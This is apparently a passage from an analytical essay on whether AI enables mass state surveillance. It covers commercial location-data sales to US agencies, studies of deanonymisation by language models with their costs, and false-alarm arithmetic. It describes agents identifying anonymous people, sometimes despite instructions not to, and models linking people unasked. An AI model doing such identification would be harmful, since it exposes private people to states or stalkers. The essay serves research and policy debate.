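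Schneier on Security's *Surveillance by Algorithm* replies that automated scanning is still a serious invasion of privacy. It explains that the NSA did not count data as "collected" until a computer search had picked out a particular person. Posner was also writing about computers that searched for names, addresses and telephone numbers. A language model can read a message, classify its author as disloyal and add her to a watchlist, so she could miss her flight even if no officer ever read what she wrote. The airport scanner protects privacy because it can check for only one thing, whereas officials can ask a language model any question.

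### False alarms, law, force and collapse

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), the political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian dispute step 4. They argue that any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. If it is low, the system flags innocent people and provokes a backlash, but if it is high, the system misses real opponents. Because real opponents are rare, even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent people, and they do not expect better technology to change this. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials adjust the figures to please their superiors. However, they accept that AI helps a state identify somebody it already suspects.

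Existing law may block steps 2 and 5. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Nazzaro that it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wants Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law, and the Pentagon agrees. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, notes that "mass surveillance" is not a term in that law. He knows of no statute against filming traffic from aircraft, but says that targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". Michael Dorf, a law professor, argued in *Verdict* that Anthropic still had good reasons to want explicit limits in its contract.

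Information may also matter less to a dictatorship than force, which would weaken the link between steps 4 and 5. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women kept defying it, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias, in a crackdown that may have killed more than 30,000 people. Pei expects China's Communist Party to fall back on harsher repression if its surveillance deteriorates. Still, surveillance may help a violent regime a great deal if it finds the organisers before the crowds gather.

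East Germany is a counterexample to step 6, since it watched its citizens closely and collapsed anyway. Anastasopoulos and Lian think fear makes such states fragile, because people who feign loyalty also hide from their rulers how unpopular the government is. Pei says that China's system copes because its two main watch lists cover slightly under 1 per cent of the population, and that it could be overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 per cent to protest. These weaknesses exist because people can keep their opinions to themselves and because other people have to do the watching, both of which Amodei expects powerful AI to change.

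## What records governments can buy and combine

Steps 1 and 2 of the argument are that records exist on nearly everyone and that a state can obtain them without suspecting anyone in particular. Contracts, regulators' complaints and a few official admissions let us check both claims, at least for the United States.

### From a weather app to an agency

The trade in phone locations is the best documented. Suppose Denise Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, opens her weather app outside the church hall at five past seven on Thursday evening. Citizen Lab's *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by a research group at the University of Toronto, and the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc*, a complaint from the Federal Trade Commission, together show how that moment could reach a government analyst:

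1. Denise has let the app see her location so that it can show the local forecast. Her phone gives the app her coordinates and its advertising identifier, a string of letters and digits that stays the same from one app to the next.
2. The app has space for an advertisement, and an exchange auctions it in less than a second. To help bidders decide what Denise is worth to them, the exchange sends out her identifier, her location, her phone model and sometimes her age and interests.
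3. Dozens or hundreds of firms receive these details. Only one gets to show her an advertisement, but the others have already seen the data, and a firm can join the auction just to collect it.
4. A data broker, which either took part in the auction or bought from someone who did, files the record with everything else it holds under the same identifier.
5. The broker sells the data to a company that deals with governments. Gravy Analytics passed its locations to a subsidiary, Venntel, which sold them to public-sector customers.
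6. An analyst draws a shape around the church hall on a map, gets a list of the identifiers inside it that evening, and follows one of them back to the house where it spends the night.

Some apps bypass the auction and send users' locations directly to a location company, using code the company gives the developer. One such company, X-Mode, offered developers $1,500 a month for an app with 50,000 daily users in the United States, or three cents a user.

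Denise agreed to share her location with a weather app, but it is hard to argue that she agreed to the rest. According to the FTC, one of Gravy's suppliers asked people for their location under the heading "Let's get you some cash" and did not mention brokers or governments. The allegations never went to trial, but in January 2025 the FTC finalised an order restricting how Gravy and Venntel sell location data from sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship (FTC, 2025). Penlink, which now sells Webloc, told Citizen Lab that its suppliers get consent and filter out sensitive places. If the filtering works well, Denise's trail might omit the church hall but would still include her home.

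Gravy claimed to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It wanted coordinates to five decimal places, or roughly one metre, and the FTC concluded that they could show which room a person was in. That is doubtful, because a phone's recorded position indoors can easily be wrong by more than the width of a room, however many decimal places it has. Denise's record would place her at the church hall, but it probably would not show whether she was at the tenants' meeting or the choir practice next door.

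### Known purchases

Journalists and Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon uncovered most of what is publicly known about the American government's data purchases. In April 2020 Special Operations Command, which runs the military's commando units, bought extra licences for Locate X, a tool for searching phone locations by drawing on a map. The journalist Cox (2020) found the contract in procurement records and reported it in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*. The licences, which also covered a text-analysis product, cost about $90,600, slightly less than the average American wiretap cost in 2025. The command said it used the software for missions overseas.

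Cox also found that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, was sending its users' locations to X-Mode, which sold data to military contractors. Cox had described two separate data streams, but Just Security later conflated them and reported that the command had bought the prayer app's data. Cox knew of no particular operation that used data of this kind. X-Mode's lawyers confirmed to Wyden's office that the company was selling data from phones inside the United States to military customers through contractors. Muslim Pro stopped sharing data with X-Mode after the article appeared.

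The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in a January 2021 memo that it was paying another agency to buy phone location data from around the world. It moved the American data to a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from lawyers, a compliance office and senior leaders. They had received that approval five times in two and a half years. The memo appears in a report on commercial data that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence commissioned from a panel of advisers (ODNI, 2022). The small number of approvals is some evidence that agencies buy far more data than they look at, but the agency set the procedure itself, and a later director could loosen it.

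Other agencies bought internet traffic data. In 2022 Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that the Navy, the Army, Cyber Command and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had all paid for Augury, a tool from the security firm Team Cymru. A procurement record described more than 550 collection points around the world and at least 100 billion new records a day. The data include netflow, which shows which computer contacted which server. Internet providers give Team Cymru this data in return for warnings about hackers. The record also listed email data, cookies and web addresses visited. Defence officials had considered installing their own sensors worldwide but expected this to cost "substantially more", according to documents that 404 Media described.

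Team Cymru replied that Augury holds only a limited sample and no information that ties a record to a subscriber. The claim of a limited sample is plausible, because a hundred billion records a day is about 12 for each person on Earth, and a phone may open more connections than that to load one news page. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the claim, on a website describing the tool, that it gave visibility into 93 per cent of internet traffic.

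The NSA has also bought Americans' domestic internet metadata. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Wyden (2024) wrote that it took nearly three years to make this public, and that the Pentagon agreed only after he blocked a nominee to lead the NSA.

Kash Patel confirmed on 18 March 2026 that the FBI buys personal data, after Wyden asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel said under oath that the bureau "uses all tools" and does buy commercially available information, according to FedScoop (2026). The Washington Times (2026) treated this as an admission about location data and a reversal of what Patel's predecessor told Congress in 2023. Patel's quoted reply didn't mention location, but given the question, the natural reading is that it included location data.

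| Buyer | What it bought | Date | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Operations Command | Phone locations (Locate X) and a text-analysis tool | Bought April 2020 | About $90,600 |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Phone locations worldwide | Disclosed January 2021 | Not public |
| Navy, Army, Cyber Command, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency | Internet traffic (Augury) | Reported September 2022 | At least $3.5 million in all |
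| NSA | Domestic internet metadata | Disclosed January 2024 | Not public |
| Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Phone locations (Webloc) and social-media searches (Tangles) | September 2025 to September 2026 | Up to $2.3 million |
| FBI | Commercially available information | Confirmed March 2026 | Not public |

The true list is almost certainly longer. The ODNI's advisers found that the 18 intelligence agencies had no proper catalogue of the data they bought, and that earlier attempts to compile one from procurement records had failed. In November 2026, Sherman was still calling on Congress to make federal police disclose what they buy (*Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, 2026). The known prices are tiny by government standards, so cost will not stop a state from acquiring this data.

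### How police and immigration agencies use the data

*CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on an internal document Cox obtained, that US Customs and Border Protection used advertising data to track phones. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began buying such data in 2019. In 2023, an internal report found that ICE and other parts of the Department of Homeland Security had broken federal law through these purchases. ICE said it had stopped using the data late that year, but by September 2025 it was paying for Webloc.

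A Webloc customer can look up every phone that was in an area, find phones that were in two areas within a given period, and set an alert for when a phone appears somewhere new. The records go back three years. According to a vendor's document from 2021, Webloc covered 500 million devices, but Citizen Lab could not establish its current coverage. Webloc is an add-on to Tangles, which searches social media, forums and some messaging groups and builds profiles of the people it finds. In 2020 Homeland Security used Tangles to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, Oregon. Cushing's *locate x* describes a leaked list of tools available throughout ICE, which also includes facial recognition apps and software for approaching people undercover online.

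The few figures on use suggest that police use these systems for ordinary detective work. Los Angeles police queried their Tangles and Webloc system 1,319 times in 2023, or fewer than four times a day in a city of nearly four million people. Dallas police said that their department did not use Webloc widely. Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought the system for sex-trafficking cases and then used it to find a cigarette thief. They searched for phones that had been near several of the thefts, and the results led them to an apartment, a workplace and a former girlfriend. The investigation was targeted, although it began with everyone nearby. But Tucson police also used money meant for border security to monitor protests with the system when presidential candidates visited.

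The trade extends beyond the United States. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022, according to documents and anonymous sources that the journalist Szabolcs Panyi gathered with Citizen Lab. In March 2026, the month before a national election, another Hungarian agency bought six Webloc licences, dozens for Tangles and almost two dozen for CoAnalyst, an investigation tool that uses generative AI. That agency shares the tools with other intelligence and police agencies, and no judge oversees how these agencies collect intelligence. People in Hungarian intelligence circles told Panyi they worried that the government could use the tools against journalists and the opposition.

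Citizen Lab also sent 96 freedom-of-information requests to authorities in Europe. Thirty-nine of the British police forces it asked would neither confirm nor deny holding information on Webloc. This is weak evidence that they use it, since police often answer questions about surveillance that way, but it means nobody outside government can say how far the trade has spread.

### Joining the files

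Bought records become more useful when combined with records a government already has, such as tax returns, benefit claims and visa applications. American agencies have traditionally kept these records separate. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, directing agencies to give designated federal officials access to all their unclassified records. It also called for access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The next month the Internal Revenue Service agreed to help ICE use tax records to find people, which led to lawsuits. Homeland Security also expanded a system for checking immigrants' status so that officials could search it in bulk by Social Security number.

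These measures give the same officials access to many files, but those files must still be linked to create a single file on every American. Palantir, the maker of Gotham, also supplies ICE with FALCON-SA, which searches government and commercial databases for connections between people that investigators had not noticed. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a newer system, ImmigrationOS, to help it choose whom to deport and track each case.

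In October 2026, Homeland Security planned to give Penlink a no-bid contract for one platform holding live wiretaps, call records, emails, phone locations, financial records and social media, according to *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026), which cited the official notice. ICE's criminal investigators would search billions of these records by asking an AI assistant questions in plain English. The platform would not hold everything on everyone, because some of the records, including the wiretaps, would come from court orders against particular people. But it would let investigators search those records together with data the government can buy without a judge's approval.

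With number-plate cameras, police create new records instead of buying existing ones. Lowry attributes 20 billion scans a month to Flock's cameras, which is about 70 for each registered vehicle in the United States, or a little over two a day. A commuter in a city with cameras may pass ten a day, and a farmer none. Police departments can share access to their cameras, so one department can search cameras far outside its own area. In May 2025 a sheriff's office in Texas searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for one woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said the search was made out of concern for her safety.

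### What is for sale and what is out of reach

Location records come from two main sources. Data brokers sell records collected by phone apps. Phone companies hold more complete records, covering practically every customer with a working phone, but American agencies generally need a warrant to demand them. Both sources track the phone, so if someone leaves it at home, the records will place them there.

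Some purchase histories are for sale. Brokers compile them from loyalty cards, warranty forms and competitions, and Tangles can analyse payments on Venmo, an app where many people leave their transactions visible. Gravy instead guessed what people bought from where they went, and sold lists with names such as "McDonald's Breakfast Diners". An agency that wants the bank's own records usually has to demand them. Cash leaves a record of the withdrawal but not of what the person bought. People who avoid banks can still appear in other records. LexisNexis, which advertises 84 billion records, promotes some of them as a way to find more of the 63 million American adults who make little or no use of a bank.

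Search companies seldom sell their logs, so an agency that wants to know what Denise typed will probably need a court order. It can more easily learn which websites she opened afterwards, because advertising firms track browsing and Augury's customers may see some of it in transit. But most sites now encrypt their traffic, so someone who intercepts it can usually see that she visited a medical website but not which page she read.

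Governments can buy some communication metadata, as the NSA has done, but they generally need a legal demand to get the call records that phone companies hold. The content of messages is much harder to get. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt them, and the provider could not hand over readable copies even under a court order. A state can still read the messages by putting spyware on a phone or an informer in the group. Hungary, for example, used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and opposition politicians. Both methods take effort for each phone or group, so encryption pushes a government back towards targeted surveillance. Encryption is probably the strongest technical obstacle to a total surveillance state, and the one most often left out of the six-step argument.

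### Missing people and wrong profiles

The ODNI's advisers wrote that commercial data now "includes information on nearly everyone", and that it is as sensitive as information that once could be collected only by investigating a particular person. That supports step 1, but some information on nearly everyone is much less than a continuous record of what they do. Webloc's 500 million devices would cover about 6 per cent of the world's population, even if each belonged to a different person. X-Mode claimed 25 million devices a month in the United States, or about one for every 13 people. Gravy boasted that a company had found 60 per cent of its customers in Gravy's database, which means the other 40 per cent were missing.

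Phone settings have made these gaps larger. Apple requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps, and Google has set weaker limits on Android. Citizen Lab found that both have restricted the supply of location data. Collectors have responded by concentrating on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. When they can't get precise coordinates, they estimate the city from the phone's internet address, which would put Denise somewhere in Fresno.

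The profiles that brokers build from the records are less reliable than the records themselves. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?* (2019), Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield tested more than 90 audience lists from 19 data brokers and found that they were often wrong. Compared with choosing people at random, the lists improved the chance of finding someone with a particular trait by between 0 and 77 per cent on average. *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* (2024), by Neumann, Tucker and other colleagues, found that brokers were less likely to have information on poorer people, and less likely to be right about them, partly because poorer people own fewer devices and spend less time online.

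Such errors can arise when brokers label people by the places they visit. Gravy's "Likely Republican Voter" list consisted of people who had attended Republican events or visited places associated with conservative topics, whatever their reason for going. But these studies tested brokers' guesses about people. An agency can buy the underlying coordinates and draw its own conclusions, so inaccurate profiles are a better reason to distrust brokers' labels than to doubt that the data is dangerous.

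The coordinates have errors too, as the industry admits. Citizen Lab replies that for targeted surveillance it makes no difference if 90 per cent of the data is flawed, as long as the target's phone is in it. That is right, but the data is less useful for watching everybody, because a detective can check one phone's trail against other evidence, and nobody could do that by hand for a whole population.

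Step 2 is better supported than step 1. American agencies have bought data on millions of people they did not suspect of anything, and a state that can order companies to hand over their records does not need to buy them from brokers. Such a state can also treat missing data as grounds for suspicion. In Xinjiang, giving up a smartphone was a reason for the police to look into someone.

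## How language models link records and identify people

Much of the data that agencies buy doesn't include names. A phone's data trail has an advertising identifier, and a forum post has a username. Re-identification means finding the real person behind such records. Step 4 of the argument is that language models can do this, and can read what people have written, at a cost a state can afford and an error rate it can accept. Researchers now have reasonable figures for the cost, but they have measured accuracy only in a few settings, most of them easier than the real task.

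### Linking records before language models

Around 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney paid twenty dollars for the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave each voter's name, address, postcode, sex and date of birth. Many American states were releasing hospital records that left out names but kept the last three details, so anyone with both files could match them and learn who had which diagnosis. Sweeney explained why this works in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000). Cambridge's five postcodes, two sexes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, for only 54,805 voters. From 1990 census figures she estimated that postcode, sex and birth date would single out 87 per cent of Americans. Golle repeated the estimate with the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63 per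 cent.

To name someone from a unique combination of details, an attacker also needs a second list that ties the combination to a name. Sweeney later tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, about 579 of whom had given all three details. She named 241 of them, or 42 per cent, according to Schneier on Security's *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (2013). The project confirmed 97 per cent of those names, allowing for nicknames.

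Richer records single people out even without a birth date. Netflix once published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a programming contest. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) found that subscribers rated only a fraction of the films, and that the vast majority had no close match in the data. An attacker who knew between two and eight of a person's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, could therefore often find that person's record. The researchers matched users of a public film website to their Netflix records by comparing ratings, which revealed those users' apparent political preferences.

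People's movements are just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Making the data less precise helped only a little. In *Unique in the shopping mall*, de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues found that the shops and dates of four card payments singled out 90 per cent of 1.1 million people. These shares fall slowly as the number of people grows. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four places and times would still single out at least 73 per cent of 20 million people.

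All of these methods need two tables with the same kinds of column. Sweeney matched records by birth date, and the Netflix attack matched them by film, rating and date. Writing has no columns, so a skilled investigator had to work out who wrote it, which could take hours for each account. Investigators did this only for people who seemed worth the effort.

Language models add less where good tables already exist. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the Netflix task with a pool of 1,000 subscribers and only general instructions. When the agents knew eight of a person's ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right row 99 per cent of the time, against about 98 per cent for the older method, so the main advantage was that nobody had to write a special program. When they knew only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right row 79 per cent of the time and the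 older method 56 to 60 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method.

### From forum posts to a name

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from their ordinary writing, as an investigator would. People who hide their identity do not usually confirm it afterwards, so the researchers used cases where they already knew the answer. They collected accounts whose owners had openly linked them to a LinkedIn profile, removed the names, links and usernames, and checked whether a model could match each account to its profile. They also split individual users' Reddit histories in two and checked whether a model could match the halves.

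In the simplest test, an AI agent received a summary of what somebody had written on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and searched the web for the author. It correctly named 226 of 338 people, or 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for the other 87, so 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent named only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for comments on their CVs. Many of their posts discussed software in general terms and never mentioned an employer or a project.

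The researchers also tested the agent on people who were actually anonymous. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, after removing names and some other details. The agent tried to identify the 33 who had discussed their past research, and suggested names for 11 of them. The researchers compared the transcripts with the scientists' public profiles and judged nine of the 11 names (82 per cent) to be correct. They could not be certain because there were no confirmed identities to check against.

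An agent that searches the open web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of the work the search engine did. For larger experiments Lermen and colleagues therefore built a system with four stages. Suppose Denise Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, posts on a tenants' forum under a made-up name, and an official wants to match that account to one of many named profiles:

1. Extract. A language model reads everything the account has posted and writes a short description, for instance that the author keeps books, lives in Fresno and has a sister.
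2. Search. Software turns each description into a long list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and finds the named profiles that are closest. This is fast enough to work on millions of profiles.
3. Reason. A model compares the account with everyone on the resulting shortlist and picks the likeliest person, or nobody. In some of the tests a stronger model then checked the choice.
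4. Calibrate. The system estimates how confident it is in each match, and the operator decides how much confidence to require before accepting one.

That last decision trades precision against recall. Precision is the share of the system's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of matchable people it finds. An operator who insists on near certainty will make few mistakes but miss many people. The table gives recall at 99% precision, where one match in a hundred is wrong.

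| Task | People sought | Size of pool | Recall with the older, Netflix-style method | Recall with language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a named LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match one user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match one user's Reddit posts from before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

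On the LinkedIn task, the search stage alone reached only 4.4 per cent. Most of the improvement came from having a model read the shortlist and reason about it, which used to require a person. The task also started with a known name and looked for what that person had written under another name, which would suit a government.

The gap between 45.1 and 2.8 per cent comes largely from the material being matched. A LinkedIn profile lists employers, schools and dates, many of which a programmer will eventually mention on a forum. In the film test, the system had only opinions about films to work from, and almost half of the users had discussed just one film in both places. When the operator accepted one wrong match in ten, the system found 3 per cent of the users with a single film in common and 48 per cent of those with ten or more. A person who discusses only films is still hard to find, but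 few people post about nothing else for years.

### Larger crowds and people with no match

A real search would involve far more than 89,000 candidates. Lermen and colleagues reran the LinkedIn task with pools of different sizes, accepting one wrong match in ten. Recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. They fitted a line to these results, on which recall drops by about nine percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. Extending the line, they projected recall of 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for 100 million. For the whole population of the United States, the same line gives about 23 per cent. These projections are uncertain because they go far beyond the largest pool tested, but the slow decline within the tested range suggests that being one of many candidates offers limited protection against identification.

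The main tests also assumed that everyone the system looked for was somewhere in the pool. Often they will not be, and every such search is a chance to name a stranger. Lermen and colleagues express the problem in a formula:

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)U)

π is the share of accounts that have a true match in the pool. T is the share of those accounts that the system matches correctly, and F is the share that it matches to the wrong person. U is the share of accounts without a true match for which the system still names somebody. When true matches are rare, the share of the system's identifications that are correct depends mostly on U. The researchers ran the system on 5,000 accounts with a match and 5,000 without. They calculated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system could find about 9 per cent of the matches, and nine in ten of its identifications would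 be correct.

This result is much less reliable than it looks. If 1,000 of 10 million accounts have a true match and the system finds 90 of them, it can make only ten false matches, or one per million accounts, and still be right nine times out of ten. A test on 5,000 accounts cannot measure an error rate that low. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the test would still have shown no errors more than a third of the time, but a search of all 10 million accounts would produce about 2,000 false matches alongside the 90 correct ones. Lermen and colleagues call their conclusion a conjecture. States face a similar problem whenever they screen a whole population for something rare.

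They also admit that their edited Hacker News profiles were "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts", because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. They argue that this inflates recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a cautious system should not guess more wildly about other people. Even if they are right, their own formula shows that if fewer people can be found and the number of wrong guesses stays the same, a larger share of the matches will be wrong.

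For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, all of whom had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to a web page. The best AI agents named 47 to 48 per cent of them. When Wen and Li used a weaker model on all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published, most of them with ordinary workers, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because of the weaker model and because some correct guesses may have been impossible to verify. Even so, as Wen and Li warn, 48 per cent should not be read as the share of the public that an agent can name.

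Wen and Li also asked the agents to rate their confidence in each name, and the ratings were fairly reliable. For the six strongest set-ups, between 18 and 45 per cent of all suggested names were right, but among those with a high confidence rating, 89 to 97 per cent were right. An operator can therefore discard most of the wrong names without paying anyone to check them.

Search histories may be more revealing than interviews. In 2006 the internet company AOL released customers' search logs without their names. Ko and colleagues picked 40 logs with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or hobbies, and an agent named ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public sources. Because the researchers chose logs that looked promising, this one-in-four rate can't be assumed to hold for AOL's customers in general. The agent also named one person from 30 ChatGPT conversations that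 came from the researchers' own group.

### Inferring traits and reading movements

A government that already knows someone's name may care more about what sort of person they are. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes a 2024 test by Staab and others in which a model guessed writers' traits, such as location, income and sex, from short pieces of public text. Its first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, and it was 240 times as fast as human investigators at about a hundredth of the cost. Lermen and colleagues mention a later system, AutoProfiler, that reached 85 to 92 per cent. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) found that only 5.8 per cent of the privacy research it reviewed dealt with inferences of this kind.

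These figures are limited evidence of the risk to dissidents. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) lists the eight traits that Staab's group worked with: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. The tests did not cover political loyalty, which a model would have to infer to produce Amodei's list of silent dissenters.

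Agents can also identify people from location data. Thees and colleagues recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and generated three weeks of artificial phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agents inferred the home from where the phone was at night and the workplace from where it was during working days. They then looked up the addresses and searched public directories and company websites for a person who matched both. They named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. The researchers had established by hand that 25 of the volunteers could be identified from public sources, so the agents identified 72 per cent of those. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average and took 17 minutes. A 2007 study of 172 drivers named about 5 per cent of them using simple rules and an online telephone directory.

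The sample was small, and the agents had help from a Swiss register that shows how many homes each building contains. They often failed when a person lived in a large block of flats. Real location trails from a data broker would be messier, but would also include revealing stops, such as Denise's church hall, which the researchers left out.

A government needs this detective work less than a stalker does, because tax and driving-licence files already show who lives at most addresses. If Denise's phone spends every night at the same house in Fresno, an official with those files could probably name her with an ordinary database search. Language models make more difference to what a state can learn from writing, for which it has no ready-made index.

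### Rewriting text and other defences

People usually anonymise documents with software that removes names, places and dates, but this no longer works well. Wen and Li applied it to 143 of their artificial interviews in which at least one agent had already identified the person, and at least one agent still did so in 85 per cent of them. The clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a length of time. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the agents' average success rate from 75 to 34 per cent. Some agents detected the contradictions, though, and treated them as transcription errors.

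Language models can also remove identifying details from text. Li and colleagues built a system that looks for passages that could identify the speaker, blanks them out and fills the gaps with vaguer wording. They tested it on 53 real interviews whose speakers AI agents had previously identified. With ordinary name removal, the agents still identified between 26 and 40 of the speakers, depending on the model. An earlier method that used a language model reduced this to between 10 and 12. The new system reduced it to between zero and seven, while keeping roughly three-quarters of the information a researcher would want. Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) trained a model in *AgentStealth* that is small enough to run on a person's own device, so people can disguise a post without sending it to a company.

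Rewriting is useful to a hospital or university that wants to publish interviews safely. It helps Denise much less, because her old posts are already online in her own words, and she can't rewrite her phone's location history. A government with legal power over the forum can demand the email address behind her account instead of inferring who she is. A language model offers a way to identify her without asking the forum or a judge.

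AI companies could try to stop their models from identifying people. When Wen and Li told the agents not to identify anyone, average success fell to 22 per cent. But in more than a third of the cases where an agent withheld the name, the agent had already found it during its search. Ko and colleagues found that models also made links nobody had asked for. They gave models two small tables with one person in common and asked a harmless business question. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 25 per cent or less. A rule against officials asking who somebody is would therefore not always prevent them from finding out.

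Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can block this use, because each stage looks like innocent summarising, searching or ranking. They are more hopeful about limiting how much data outsiders can download from a platform. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's test were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. A state that used one would not need an AI company's permission, and the company would have no record of what the state did.

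### What identification and reading would cost

At $1 to $4 per person, trying to identify a million people would cost $1 million to $4 million. For 330 million people, roughly the population of the United States, it would cost $330 million to $1.3 billion. The average American wiretap in 2025 cost as much as 23,000 to 93,000 of these attempts. At 17 minutes per attempt, a thousand agents working at once could try to identify a million people in under two weeks.

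Failed attempts raise the cost of each correct name. If two-thirds of attempts succeed, as on Hacker News, a correct name costs $1.50 to $6. If only 3.4 per cent succeed, as with Anthropic's interviews, it costs $29 to $116, which is still a trivial amount for a government that wants to identify a particular person.

Reading costs even less. Suppose a state wanted a model to read 5,000 words a day by or about each of 330 million people. That is 1.65 trillion words a day, or about 2.1 trillion tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies usually charge. Prices differ greatly between models. At an assumed ten cents per million tokens, the reading would cost about $215,000 a day, or $78 million a year, which is 24 cents per person. A better model at $2 per million tokens would cost about $1.6 billion a year.

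People could not do this at any realistic price. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs 20 minutes for 5,000 words, so the job would take almost 14 million full-time readers, far more than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ever had. This is the best evidence that language models remove the old limit on how much text can be read. The conclusion would hold even if the assumed price were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

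Both estimates leave out a great deal. The state must obtain the 5,000 words, and much of what people say is never recorded or travels in encrypted messages. It must also store the material and pay for the model's written answers, which usually cost more per token than reading does. Reading each day's words once would not connect them with last year's words or with anybody else's. Someone must also check the results and act on them. If the model flagged 1 per cent of people each day and an officer spent ten minutes on each, checking them would take about 69,000 officers. At $50,000 each, their pay would total $3.4 billion a year, more than forty times the cost of the reading at ten cents per million tokens.

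## Errors and false alarms when a whole population is screened

The amount of checking a state has to do depends on how many of the system's flags are wrong, which depends heavily on how rare its targets are. If they are very rare, a system that classifies almost everyone correctly can still produce a list of suspects who are nearly all innocent. Sceptics use this to dispute the second half of step 4, the claim that a state can tolerate the error rate.

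### Searching for something rare

Suppose that 3,000 of the 330 million people in the United States are plotting a terrorist attack. An agency runs everyone's records through a system with 99 per cent recall, which finds 2,970 of the plotters. The system also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people (its false positive rate), or about 330,000 people. The agency ends up with some 333,000 names, and under 1 per cent of them belong to plotters.

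The share of a population that has the trait is called the base rate. If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

Precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

When a system catches most of the people it is looking for, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if those people outnumber the false alarms. In this example, one person in 110,000 is a plotter and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, so false alarms outnumber plotters by about 110 to one.

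The objection is much older than language models. In *We're Giving Up Privacy and Getting Little in Return*, Schneier calculated the error rate for suspicious events instead of people, and found that police would have to investigate 27 million potential plots a day to find one real plot a month. In 2008 the US National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" (quoted in The Noisy Channel, 2008).

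Such a system would not necessarily be useless. If an officer could clear one name a day, about 1,500 officers could check the whole list in a year, and they would find one plotter for every 112 people they investigated. Some governments would consider that worthwhile. But a day is rarely enough to rule out a secret plot, and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is a very generous assumption. At 1 per cent, there would be 3.3 million false alarms, and only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

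### Adding a second automated review

The agency could instead have a second model examine everyone the first one flagged. Suppose the second model flags 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent people. About 2,670 plotters and 3,300 innocent people would remain, so about 45 per cent of the people still flagged would be plotters. A large agency could investigate these 6,000 or so people properly. A third review with the same error rates would leave about 2,400 plotters and 33 innocent people.

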